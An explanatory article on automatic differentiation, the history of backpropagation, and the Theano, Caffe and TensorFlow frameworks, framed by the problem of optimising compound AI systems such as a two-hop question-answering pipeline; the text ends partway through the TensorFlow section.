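# Automatic differentiation and the optimisation of compound AI systems

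## What is a compound AI system, and what does it mean to optimise one?

Automatic differentiation (autodiff) computes the derivatives of a function, exact up to rounding error, by applying the chain rule of calculus to each operation in the program that evaluates the function. It is best known for its use in training neural networks, where the derivatives show how to change each number inside the network to reduce its errors. Many AI applications now consist of several parts, only some of which are neural networks. Since about 2023, researchers have been trying to build a tool that improves these systems as routinely as autodiff improves a single network. They have borrowed most of their vocabulary from neural-network training.

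### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters or weights. The loss is a single number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one per parameter, and each derivative gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

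$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by its only parameter, $w$. With $w = 3$ and an input of 2, the output is 6. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16 and its derivative with respect to $w$ is −16. With a step size of 0.05, $w$ moves to 3.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Real training repeats this update many times, changing millions or billions of parameters at once.

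To get all those derivatives, the software needs a computation graph, which records the operation that produced each value and the values that went into it. In the toy network, the operations are multiply, subtract and square, in that order. Backpropagation, the form of autodiff that neural networks use, goes backwards through the graph from the loss to the parameters. It works only where the operations are differentiable, which roughly means that a tiny change in the input makes a proportionately tiny change in the output.

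A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and it can write whole answers by doing this repeatedly. Its prompt is the text it starts from, which usually contains instructions and the case at hand, and sometimes a few worked examples. A retriever takes a query and returns the best-matching documents from a collection such as Wikipedia. A tool is any outside program the system can call, such as a database, a calculator or a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the result.

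### From one model to a system

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues popularised the term "compound AI system" in a February 2024 post on the Berkeley AI Research blog, *The shift from models to compound AI systems*. They defined it as a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as several calls to models, retrievers or external tools. They contrasted this with an AI model, which is simply a statistical model. The components can be repeated calls to the same model. In one of their examples, Google tested Gemini on general knowledge by sampling 32 worked answers to each question and returning the most common one if enough of them agreed. Another example is AlphaCode 2, which generates up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem and then filters and scores them.

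In early 2024, Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons for expecting compound AI systems to spread. First, they thought that many tasks improve more with better engineering than with a bigger model. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while a system that samples many solutions and tests each one might reach 80%. Second, a model's knowledge stops at its training data, so recent or access-restricted information has to come from elsewhere. Third, a system gives developers more control, because ordinary code can filter a model's output or check its facts. Fourth, applications have different budgets. An inline code suggestion must cost almost nothing, while a user might happily pay a few dollars for a correct legal opinion, far more than a single model call costs.

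As evidence that the shift was under way, they reported a finding by colleagues at the software company Databricks that 60% of language-model applications used some form of retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps. Their forecast that compound systems would last even as models improved has held up reasonably well so far. In May 2026 the Association for Computing Machinery held its first conference on the subject, and ACM CAIS's *Review Instructions* call this way of building "a dominant paradigm in deployed AI". The organisers of such a conference would be inclined to think so, of course, and the designs have moved on. InfoQ's *The Evolution of Agentic Harnesses* describes a progression from simple chains of prompts, through graphs with branches and retries, to harnesses that execute code. (A harness is the code around a language model that supplies its context, tools and control flow.)

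*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 methods, found no universally accepted definition of a compound AI system and noted that people use "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program" for much the same thing. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automatic prompt improvement, counts any modular system with one or more language-model calls, so a single prompt qualifies. Two of that paper's six benchmarks, both in mathematics, use a system with only one model call, so gains on them are not evidence that a method can handle interactions between several components.

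### A two-hop question-answering system

A small system will serve as the running example. It answers questions that no single document settles. The standard collection of these is *HotpotQA* (2018), with about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia, and one of the paper's own illustrations is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" An encyclopedia article about the band gives the name Thom Yorke, and an article about Yorke gives the date. Yorke is the "bridge entity", the link that takes the reader from one document to the other. The system makes the same two hops:

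1. It searches, using the user's question as the query.
2. A language model summarises what came back. Here the summary ought to mention Thom Yorke.
3. A language model receives the question and the summary and writes a second query, perhaps "Thom Yorke date of birth".
4. The system searches again with the new query.
5. A language model writes the final answer from what the system has gathered.

Each of these components is a module, with its own inputs, outputs and adjustable parts. A rollout is one complete run on one question, together with its score. The execution trace is the record of what every module received and produced during the run. Agrawal and colleagues used a version of this system with another summary after the second search. Researchers still use the design to test new methods. For example, *AgentGrad*, a September 2026 paper on prompt optimisation, includes it among its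 benchmarks.

The same paper lists the ways the pipeline can fail. The query may be too vague, the bridge entity may never turn up, the summary may keep the wrong details, or the documents may not support the final answer. In each case, the user sees only a wrong date. If the summary leaves out Yorke's name, the query writer has little chance of writing a good query, and the answer writer will fail however good its own prompt is. Working out which module was responsible is the problem of credit assignment. Neural networks have this problem too, and the gradient handles it by giving each parameter its own derivative.

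### What there is to adjust

The easiest thing to change is the wording of the prompts. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, the module that writes the second search query started with a one-line prompt: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Automatic optimisation expanded this to several hundred words, and nothing else about the module had to change. The new prompt explained that the first search had already used the original question, that the second query should target documents that were still missing, and that paraphrasing the question would waste the second search. It also included an example in which the summary covers the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the module should search for the region.

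Prompts can also include worked examples, usually called demonstrations, such as a question and a summary followed by a good second query. Further training can change the language models' weights if the developer has access to them, but developers often lack that access with the strongest commercial models. Smaller settings also matter, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

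All of these leave the five steps in place. A developer could also change the layout, for example by adding a module that checks the answer against the documents, skipping the second search when the first was enough, or allowing a third. Lee and colleagues treat whether a method can change the layout as a basic distinction. Of the 26 methods in their survey, 13 tune only what is inside a fixed layout, and the other 13 also let the layout change.

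### The objective

To optimise the system is to find settings for all these things that make it score as well as possible. Lee and colleagues write the goal like this:

$$\max_{\Phi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu\big(\Phi(q_i),\, m_i\big)$$

$\Phi$ (phi) is the whole system. The $q_i$ are the $N$ training tasks, and $\Phi(q_i)$ is the system's answer to task $i$. Each task may come with extra information $m_i$ that helps in marking the answer, most often the correct answer itself. The metric $\mu$ (mu) compares the system's answer with $m_i$ and returns a number. The sum divided by $N$ is the average score, and "max" over $\Phi$ means choosing the system with the highest average. Agrawal and colleagues trained their two-hop system on 150 questions. If the metric gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a system that gets 60 of them right scores 0.4, and the optimiser searches for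 a version that scores higher.

The single letter $\Phi$ hides a good deal. In the survey's notation $\Phi = (G, \mathcal{F})$, where $G$ is a graph whose nodes are the modules and whose edges show which outputs go where, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of operations that the nodes carry out. A node $k$ computes

$$Y_k = f_k(X_k;\, \Theta_k)$$

where $X_k$ is its input, $Y_k$ its output, $f_k$ its operation (a model call, say, or a search) and $\Theta_k$ its parameters. Those parameters come in two sorts, numerical ones such as weights and temperature, and textual ones such as prompts. So "parameter" now covers English sentences as well as numbers. The edges can also be conditional: whether one module passes its output to another may depend on the question and on what has happened so far in the run. That is how the formula accommodates a system that sometimes skips its second search.

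This objective lacks two things. First, it averages over training tasks, but the developer cares about questions that users have yet to ask. A prompt containing the answers to all 150 training questions would score perfectly and be useless on new ones. Agrawal and colleagues therefore define the target as the expected score over the whole range of tasks, and they set aside 300 further questions for validation and 300 for the final test. Second, the objective has no limit on the number of rollouts, so they add one. Each run of the five-step system involves three model calls and two searches, so scoring one candidate on 150 questions takes 450 model calls, and scoring a thousand candidates takes 450,000.

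The formula closely resembles the one for training a neural network, except that it has a score to raise instead of a loss to lower, and the gradient is missing. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* why the problem is intractable to solve exactly. A prompt can be any string, and the metric scores only the final result, not the intermediate steps. They also assume no access to the language models' gradients, and developers tend to have few training examples and little money for test runs.

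Even full access to the models would not remove the difficulty, because, as Zaharia and colleagues observed, search engines and code interpreters are not differentiable. The second query in the example is a string of words, so it cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, and changing one word may make the retriever return exactly the same documents or a completely different set. The retriever's output therefore has no derivative with respect to the query, and gradients cannot be computed from the wrong answer back to the first summary.

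### The analogy with backpropagation

Developers have mostly tuned compound systems by hand, rewriting prompts and rearranging steps until the results improve. In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) compared this with the early days of neural networks. They wrote that training was a similar problem until backpropagation and automatic differentiation "transformed the field by making optimization turn-key". Turn-key means that the user specifies the system and the objective, and the tool does the rest with little expert adjustment. They hoped the same could be done for compound systems, and presented TextGrad as software that works on a variety of tasks once the user has supplied the objective.

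Others also looked to the training frameworks. Zaharia and colleagues had already asked how to optimise a system of discrete components end to end, as one trains a network in PyTorch, the widely used neural-network library. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, from about the same time as TextGrad, makes the comparison with automatic differentiation in its title.

The argument rests on the claim that autodiff made training neural networks routine, and on a bet that something comparable can exist where derivatives do not. TextGrad replaces the derivative with written criticism from a language model, explaining how a prompt or another piece of text should change to improve the result. It calls this criticism a textual gradient and openly acknowledges that "gradient" is a metaphor. Such criticism is very different from a derivative. In the toy network above, −16 is the correct derivative, whereas a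 criticism of a prompt is a model's opinion, possibly a bad one, about what went wrong.

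## How does backpropagation compute a gradient, and who discovered it?

The derivative of −16 in the toy network was easy to find because the network had only one parameter and the calculation took three operations. In a large language model, the loss depends on billions of parameters through a very long series of operations. Backpropagation finds the derivative for every parameter at once, using roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. Several people discovered the method independently between the 1960s and the 1980s, many of them while working on something other than neural networks, and historians of the field still disagree about who deserves credit.

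### Other ways to get a derivative

A slightly bigger network is enough to compare the alternatives. Its loss is

$$L = \big(v \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w x + b) - y\big)^2$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the right answer, and $w$, $b$ and $v$ are the parameters. Relu, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Take $x = 2$, $y = 3$, $w = 1.5$, $b = -1$ and $v = 0.5$. Then $wx + b$ is 2, which relu leaves unchanged, and the network's output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The error is 1 − 3 = −2, and the loss is 4.

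*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes four ways to get derivatives of a function that a program computes. The oldest is to derive them by hand and code the formulas, which is slow and error-prone.

Finite differences estimate a derivative without calculus. Raising $w$ from 1.5 to 1.51 and running the network again changes the loss by −0.0399, to 3.9601. Dividing that change by the step of 0.01 gives −3.99, close to the true derivative of −4. A smaller step gives a closer estimate, but only up to a point, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so with a step of $10^{-16}$ the computer rounds $w$ back to 1.5 and the estimate is 0. Baydin and colleagues think neural networks could tolerate the inaccuracy. The larger obstacle is that every parameter needs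 its own extra run. A network with a million parameters would need a million and one runs to compute one gradient, and training needs a new gradient for every update.

Symbolic differentiation applies the rules of calculus to a formula and produces another formula, as computer algebra programs such as Mathematica do. The new formula can be enormous, which Baydin and colleagues call "expression swell". Their example starts with $x$ and repeatedly replaces the current expression $l$ with $4l(1-l)$. After three rounds the expression still fits on a short line, but its derivative, before simplification, has four long terms.

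Laue (2019), in *On the Equivalence of Automatic and Symbolic Differentiation*, argues that symbolic differentiation performs the same operations as reverse mode, the kind of autodiff behind backpropagation. This conflicts less with Baydin and colleagues than it seems to, because they blame the swelling of expressions on "careless" symbolic differentiation, which writes out the same subexpression repeatedly. A program that computed each shared subexpression only once would avoid the problem.

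Autodiff works with the actual numbers as the program runs, whereas symbolic differentiation builds formulas. This lets autodiff handle programs with branches and loops. Whichever branch the program takes, the computer executes a finite list of elementary operations, and autodiff can apply the chain rule using that list alone.

### The backward pass, by hand

The small network breaks down into six operations. The forward pass computes the values from top to bottom, and the backward pass then fills in the last column from bottom to top.

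| Operation | Value | Derivative of the loss with respect to this value |
|---|---|---|
| $p = w \cdot x$ | 3 | −2 |
| $z = p + b$ | 2 | −2 |
| $h = \mathrm{relu}(z)$ | 2 | −2 |
| $o = v \cdot h$ | 1 | −4 |
| $e = o - y$ | −2 | −4 |
| $L = e^2$ | 4 | 1 |

The derivative of the loss with respect to itself is 1. The derivative of $e^2$ is $2e$, which is −4 here, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $e$ is −4. Subtracting the fixed number $y$ doesn't affect the derivative, so the derivative with respect to $o$ is also −4.

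In the multiplication $o = v \cdot h$, a small change in $v$ changes $o$ by $h$ times as much, so the derivative for $v$ is −4 × 2 = −8. A small change in $h$ changes $o$ by $v$ times as much, so the derivative for $h$ is −4 × 0.5 = −2. Relu has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the derivative for $z$ is also −2. (At exactly 0 the slope is undefined, and software picks a value.) Addition passes the −2 on to both $p$ and $b$. Since $p = w \cdot x$, the derivative for $w$ is −2 × 2 = −4.

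So the gradient is −8 for $v$, −4 for $w$ and −2 for $b$. Each step multiplied the derivative from the operation after it by a local slope, and nothing else about the network came into it. That is why a short list of rules, one for each kind of operation, is enough for networks of any size. (In a deep network, long products of small slopes can shrink to almost nothing, the problem of vanishing gradients.)

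Backpropagation has now computed the gradient, and gradient descent uses it to update the parameters. With a step size of 0.01, $v$ moves to 0.58, $w$ to 1.54 and $b$ to −0.98. The network's output rises from 1 to 1.218 and the loss falls from 4 to about 3.18. Estimating the fall from the gradient alone gives a slightly larger value, 0.01 × (64 + 16 + 4) = 0.84, which would bring the loss to 3.16. The estimate is off because the derivatives change as the parameters move, which is also why the steps have to be small.

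In this network each value feeds only one later operation. When a value feeds several, its derivative is the sum of the contributions that come back from each of them. Suppose the designer also adds $b$ directly to the output, so that the network computes $v \cdot \mathrm{relu}(wx + b) + b$. The output is now 0, the error is −3, the loss is 9, and the derivative at the output is −6. Along the direct route, $b$ receives −6. Along the route through relu and $v$, it receives −6 × 0.5 = −3. The total is −9. In general,

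$$\bar{u}_j = \sum_{i} \bar{u}_i \, \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial u_j}$$

where $\bar{u}_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the value $u_j$, and the sum covers every value $u_i$ that the program computed directly from $u_j$.

Adding up at each junction saves a great deal of work. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, points out that one could also get a derivative by multiplying the slopes along each path through the computation graph from the parameter to the loss, then adding the products. The answer would be the same, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the depth of the graph. A computation with 30 stages in a row and two routes through each has about a billion paths from one end to the other, while the backward pass uses each of the 60 routes once.

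### Forward mode and reverse mode

Real networks work on long lists of numbers, so the slope of one operation is a whole table, the Jacobian. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. When a program applies three functions in turn, the chain rule multiplies their Jacobians:

$$J = J_3 \, J_2 \, J_1$$

$J_1$ belongs to the first function and $J_3$ to the last. Multiplying the matrices from the right or from the left gives the same result, but the amount of work can be very different.

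Forward mode starts from the right, at the inputs. It gives one input a rate of change of 1 and all the others 0, then carries these rates along with the ordinary calculation. In the small network, giving $w$ a rate of 1 produces rates of 2 for $p$, $z$ and $h$, 1 for $o$ and $e$, and −4 for the loss. The −4 is the correct derivative for $w$, but $v$ and $b$ each need a separate run.

One way to program this is with dual numbers, which have the form $a + a'\varepsilon$, where $a$ is the value, $a'$ is its rate of change, and $\varepsilon$ is a symbol whose square is defined as 0. In the last operation, squaring $-2 + \varepsilon$ gives $4 - 4\varepsilon$, which contains both the loss, $4$, and its derivative, $-4$.

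Reverse mode starts from the left, at the output, and is the backward pass from the table above. Suppose each function in the chain of three takes 1,000 numbers, the first two return 1,000 numbers, and the last returns a single loss. Computing the full gradient from the right means multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables together, which takes a billion multiplications, and the last step takes another million. Computing it from the left means multiplying a row of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 × 1,000 table twice, which takes two million multiplications in total, about 500 times fewer.

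Forward mode therefore needs one pass for each input, and reverse mode needs one for each output. Forward mode is the better choice for a function with one input and many outputs. Training a neural network is the opposite case, with perhaps billions of parameters and one loss.

### What a gradient costs

Reverse mode computes a function's whole gradient in at most a small multiple of the number of operations needed to evaluate the function, however many inputs it has. Baydin and colleagues say the multiple is always below 6 and typically 2 to 3. Griewank calls this the cheap gradient principle.

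This is because each operation in the forward pass leads to a small, fixed amount of work in the backward pass. A multiplication such as $v \cdot h$ needs two more on the way back, one for each input, making three in all. Griewank also gives a figure of exactly 3 for calculations made up of additions and multiplications, counting only the multiplications. Even specialists were slow to absorb the result. Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who complained in 1982 of a "common misconception" that computing a function of $n$ variables and its gradient takes $n + 1$ times as much work as computing the function alone. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5.

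Baydin and colleagues timed the methods on a formula for the free energy of a mixed fluid, a standard test in the automatic differentiation literature. Each figure below is the time to compute the gradient divided by the time to evaluate the formula once with the same number of variables.

| Variables | Finite differences | Forward mode | Reverse mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
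| 8 | 6.93 | 2.66 | 2.16 |
| 29 | 19.87 | 4.77 | 2.16 |
| 50 | 28.63 | 7.69 | 1.96 |

Finite differences and forward mode both ran faster than their operation counts would suggest, but their ratios keep rising as the number of variables grows, while the ratio for reverse mode stays near 2. With a single variable, reverse mode is the slowest of the three.

The principle does not extend to functions with many outputs. Griewank's example is a function that combines $n$ inputs into one number, takes its sine and multiplies the result by $m$ constants. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the function takes about 2,000 multiplications to evaluate, but its Jacobian has a million entries, most of them different, and no method can produce a million numbers in a few thousand operations. The principle applies to training because the loss is a single number.

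Reverse mode also needs extra memory, because the program has to keep values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, in reverse order. In the small network, the backward pass needed $h$ to get the derivative for $v$, the sign of $z$ for relu, and $e$ for the square. In the worst case, the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of operations.

Checkpointing saves memory by doing some of the work twice. For a calculation of 10,000 steps, the simple approach stores all 10,000 intermediate states. A program could instead save every hundredth state, for a total of 100 checkpoints. To go backwards, it returns to the last checkpoint, recomputes the 100 steps that follow, works back through them, discards their states and moves to the previous checkpoint. It never holds more than about 200 states, and the recomputation adds up to roughly one more forward pass.

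*Achieving Logarithmic Growth Of Temporal And Spatial Complexity In Reverse Automatic Differentiation* (Griewank, 1992) showed that placing checkpoints inside checkpoints makes the extra memory and the extra computation grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even a crude version that keeps halving the calculation would need only about 14 saved states and about seven extra forward passes for 10,000 steps. Griewank and Walther later wrote a routine, revolve, that generates provably optimal checkpointing schedules.

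### Who discovered it

Leibniz wrote down the chain rule in 1676, with a sign error. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, argues that backpropagation is more than the chain rule because it applies the rule to big networks efficiently, while many other ways of applying it are inefficient. The priority dispute is about who first found the efficient method and who first saw that it could train a neural network.

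Control theorists were the first to come close to backpropagation, and most of the mathematics was available by the early 1960s. They wanted to choose a series of actions, such as the steering of an aircraft over a whole flight, to minimise some quantity measured at the end. Henry Kelley published a gradient method for flight paths in 1960, and Arthur Bryson published one for decisions in several stages in 1961. The procedure simulates the flight forwards, then works backwards from the end to find how much a small change at each moment would have affected the final quantity. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, considers backpropagation only a slight generalisation of this. Schmidhuber sees a bigger gap, because the methods of the 1960s passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it, with no provision for links that skip a stage, and did not exploit the fact that most values in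 a large network affect only a few others. The first restriction would have mattered little in a plain layered network, where each layer feeds only the next one.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described the general method in his master's thesis in 1970. Griewank reports that, by Linnainmaa's own account, the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. Every operation on a computer rounds its result slightly, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how much these errors together could distort the final answer. Each error shifts the answer by approximately the error times the derivative of the answer with respect to the rounded value. In the small network, where the derivative for $h$ is −2, an error of 0.001 in $h$ would shift the loss by −0.002. Linnainmaa therefore needed the derivative of one output with respect to every intermediate value, which is what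 a backward pass provides.

Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish, and he published some of its results in English only in 1976. Griewank adds that Linnainmaa never promoted the method as an efficient way to get gradients, and that there was "little resonance" until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Linnainmaa may not have been the first, since Griewank says Gerardi Ostrowski had used the same idea about five years earlier in models of chemical processes.

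Bert Speelpenning automated reverse mode in his 1980 doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Compiling Fast Partial Derivatives of Functions Given by Algorithms*. His supervisor, Bill Gear, wanted efficient code for the Jacobians of a difficult class of differential equations. Baydin and colleagues credit the thesis with the first implementation that automatically applied the reverse-mode transformation to programs in a general-purpose language. Of all the early work, it is the closest to what a modern framework does. Griewank rediscovered reverse mode again in 1987, when a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

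Paul Werbos worked out a way to train neural networks with several layers as a doctoral student at Harvard around 1971, inspired, he says, by Freud's idea of psychic energy flowing backwards along associations. Most of this account comes from his own recollections in a 1993 interview, which Liu quotes at length. He recalls that his committee first doubted the method and later called it "too trivial and simple to be worthy of a Harvard Ph.D. thesis". One of the doubters was Yu-Chi Ho, who wrote a well-known control theory textbook with Bryson and whom some people now credit with inventing backpropagation. The political scientist Karl Deutsch saved the project by suggesting an application, and the 1974 thesis used the method to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation. Werbos published a proposal to train neural networks this way in 1982.

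David Rumelhart reinvented the method that same year without knowing of Werbos's work, by extending an existing rule for training a single layer to several layers. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton told him first that it would not work, and then that it would get stuck in local minima, which are settings that no small change can improve but that are far from the best. Hinton spent more than a year on a rival method before writing a program over a weekend to test backpropagation. He initially concluded from the weights that it had failed, but then noticed that the error was zero.

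Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper in *Nature* in 1986. It described the algorithm and reported experiments showing that the hidden layers, those between the input and the output, learned useful internal representations that nobody had designed. Cheaper computing helped, and Schmidhuber estimates that the price had fallen about a thousandfold since 1970.

Schmidhuber gives priority to Linnainmaa for the algorithm and to Werbos for applying it to neural networks, and he criticises papers from the 1980s for citing neither. He concedes that he may appear to have a conflict of interest because his history features his own group's work prominently, though that has little bearing on Linnainmaa's Finnish thesis from 1970. Liu calls Werbos the true originator, arguing that he had both priority and influence, whereas Linnainmaa had "priority but no paternity". The claim about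 influence is doubtful. Baydin and colleagues report that Werbos's work went unappreciated until David Parker, another reinventor of the method, came across it in the 1980s, and the 1986 paper that made the method famous owed nothing to Werbos. Rumelhart allowed that his group might have done "better scholarship" but regarded all of these as independent discoveries. He said his group's contribution was that "we realized what we could do with them". That seems fair, since the 1986 paper persuaded people to use the method, although Linnainmaa has the best documented claim to the general algorithm and Werbos to its use in neural networks.

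### Why the fields stayed apart

Neural-network researchers of the 1950s and 1960s missed a method that control theorists nearly had, partly because they built their networks from units that output either 0 or 1, as they believed real neurons did. The slope of such a unit is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the unit cannot pass a useful gradient backwards. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, an early learning machine, wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but he had to rely on improvised rules. Werbos recalled that when he proposed smooth units to Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in AI, Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator".

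Minsky had tried using derivatives himself, and the experience had discouraged him. According to Werbos, he once built a learning machine that changed selected variables to estimate one derivative per cycle, which is the method of finite differences. Werbos pointed out that his own method produced every derivative in one cycle, which reduced the computation in proportion to the number of parameters.

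After 1986, neural-network researchers had backpropagation, and autodiff specialists had the same algorithm in a more general form. Baydin and colleagues describe the two communities as closely connected yet somehow detached. This seems to be mostly because they called the algorithm by different names and used it for different purposes. Werbos (2006), in *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, lists "reverse mode", "full adjoint method" and "backpropagation" as names for the same calculation, developed in many fields. People trying to train networks had little reason to read about rounding errors, chemical plants or weather forecasting, where reverse mode had some of its earliest uses.

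Neural-network researchers also tended to see backpropagation as a learning rule for one type of network. Werbos (1988), in *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model*, complained that many authors equated it with Rumelhart's rule for simple layered networks. His own definition, in *Backpropagation Through Time*, covered "any large system" built from known differentiable functions, whether or not it had anything to do with neural networks. Those who held the narrower view had no obvious need for general software. They worked out the derivatives for each new design by hand and plugged them into a standard optimiser, which was tedious but manageable for a network with a few kinds of layer. Weather forecasters and oceanographers also wrote their backward passes by hand for years, and according to Griewank, the repeated effort eventually led to compilers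 that generated them.

Exceptions included SN, a neural-network simulator that Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun produced in 1988, and its successor Lush, which followed in 2002. SN combined a general-purpose programming language with autodiff. But 34 years after Speelpenning's compiler, Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, still found that people in machine learning made "scant use of available tools".

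## What did Theano, Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch each automate?

Baydin and Pearlmutter complained in 2014 that the tools went unused, shortly before that changed. Theano had been in development since 2008, and Caffe was new. TensorFlow followed in 2015 and PyTorch in January 2017. Each is a framework, a library that provides ready-made operations for building a neural network and the machinery to train it. For the small network in the previous section, all four would compute the same gradient, which is −8 for $v$, −4 for $w$ and −2 for $b$. They differ in how much of the derivation they automate and when they build the computation graph.

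### Theano: compiling a formula

Theano came from the University of Montreal. It is a compiler for mathematical expressions, which its users write in Python. A complete training step for the small network takes four statements:

```python
h = T.nnet.relu(w * x + b)
loss = (v * h - y) ** 2
gw, gb, gv = theano.grad(loss, [w, b, v])
step = theano.function([x, y], loss,
    updates=[(w, w - 0.01*gw), (b, b - 0.01*gb), (v, v - 0.01*gv)])
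```

The first three statements don't calculate any numbers. `x` and `y` are symbols that don't have values yet, while `w`, `b` and `v` are "shared variables", whose values persist from one call to the next. The first statement adds a multiplication, an addition and a relu to the computation graph, and the second adds the rest of the loss.

The third statement asks for the gradient, and Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theano* how the library finds it. Nearly every operation comes with a rule for its own derivative. The rule takes a symbol for the operation's input and another for the gradient arriving from later operations, and it returns a new expression. Theano goes backwards through the graph from the loss, applies each rule and adds the results to the same graph. For $v$ it ends up with

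$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2\,(v h - y)\, h$$

where $h$ is the node that the first statement already created. Because the new expressions reuse existing nodes, they do not swell in the way that careless symbolic differentiation does. The gradient is also an ordinary part of the graph, so the user can put it into an update rule, as the fourth statement does, or differentiate it again to get second derivatives.

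The fourth statement compiles everything. Theano copies the relevant part of the graph, rewrites it to make it faster and more accurate, and generates code in C++ or in CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs do many calculations in parallel, so they suit neural networks far better than ordinary processors do. Some of the rewrites are simple algebra, such as replacing $xy/y$ with $x$. Others reduce rounding errors. If $x$ is $10^{-17}$, a computer rounds $1 + x$ to 1 and gets 0 for $\log(1 + x)$, so Theano substitutes a routine that stays accurate for tiny values. Theano also merges successive operations on the same array into one pass. Calling `step(2, 3)` then returns the loss of 4 and updates the three parameters to the values from the hand calculation.

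So Theano automated both the calculus and much of the GPU programming, but its developers acknowledged that compilation could be slow. The time needed to rewrite a graph grew faster than the number of nodes in it, and some models with nested loops took hours to compile until improvements cut this to minutes. Users could shorten compilation by skipping most of the rewrites, but typical image networks then ran 10% to 25% slower.

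Debugging was awkward too, because the user wrote the formula before supplying the numbers. If two arrays had incompatible sizes, the failure happened inside the compiled function. Theano therefore recorded the line of Python that created each variable so that error messages could point to it. But the rewriting stage replaced many of those variables with new ones that had no line number, and in 2016 the team was still fixing the rewrites one by one.

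### Caffe: ready-made layers

Yangqing Jia wrote Caffe as a graduate student at Berkeley, mainly for convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters across them. A Caffe user lists the network's layers and their connections in a configuration file instead of writing a formula. For the small network, the file would have five entries: a data layer that supplies $x$ and $y$, an "inner product" layer that holds $w$ and $b$, a relu layer, a second inner product layer for $v$, and a loss layer.

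In Caffe (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014), each layer has a forward function, which computes outputs from inputs, and a backward function, which takes the gradient with respect to the outputs and returns the gradients with respect to the layer's parameters and inputs. Caffe calls the forward functions in order and the backward functions in reverse order, and does the bookkeeping for any arrangement of layers without a cycle.

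Programmers wrote those backward functions by hand. Caffe automated the chain rule between layers, but somebody had to work out the derivatives inside each layer. Anyone who stayed within the catalogue would never notice, and the catalogue contained everything that leading image-recognition networks used at the time. A researcher with a new idea would notice quickly. Suppose the idea is to replace relu with the smoother function $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The researcher has to derive the slope,

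$$\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big),$$

then program it in C++ and again for the GPU, because Caffe's layers come in two versions with tests to check that they agree. A mistake in the formula need not crash anything. The network may simply train badly. In Theano, the researcher would write `z * sigmoid(z)` and the library would supply the slope, which is about 1.09 at $z = 2$. Jia and colleagues thought that custom layers required "minimal effort". That is fair for a function like this one, but much less so for a complicated block with many parameters.

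Caffe's attractions were speed and reproducibility. Reproducing a published network could take months, so the Berkeley team distributed trained models with the code and settings used to produce them. They reported that Caffe could process over 40 million images a day on a single GPU, or about 2.5 milliseconds per image, although the second figure works out to only about 35 million a day. They thought it was probably the fastest implementation available, though faster ones soon followed.

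### TensorFlow: one graph across many machines

Google built TensorFlow to replace DistBelief, its earlier system for training large networks on many machines. In DistBelief, machines called parameter servers stored the parameters, and others called workers computed gradients and sent them to the servers. This suited plain gradient descent, where the server only has to subtract a multiple of each gradient, but was less suited to other update rules. The momentum method, for example, updates each parameter using a running total of its past gradients. To add it, Google's engineers had to change the parameter server's C++ code, which most users could not have done.

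*TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) uses one graph for the network's arithmetic, the parameters, their update rules, the reading of input data and the saving of progress to disk. Users can therefore add a new update rule by writing a few more nodes in Python.

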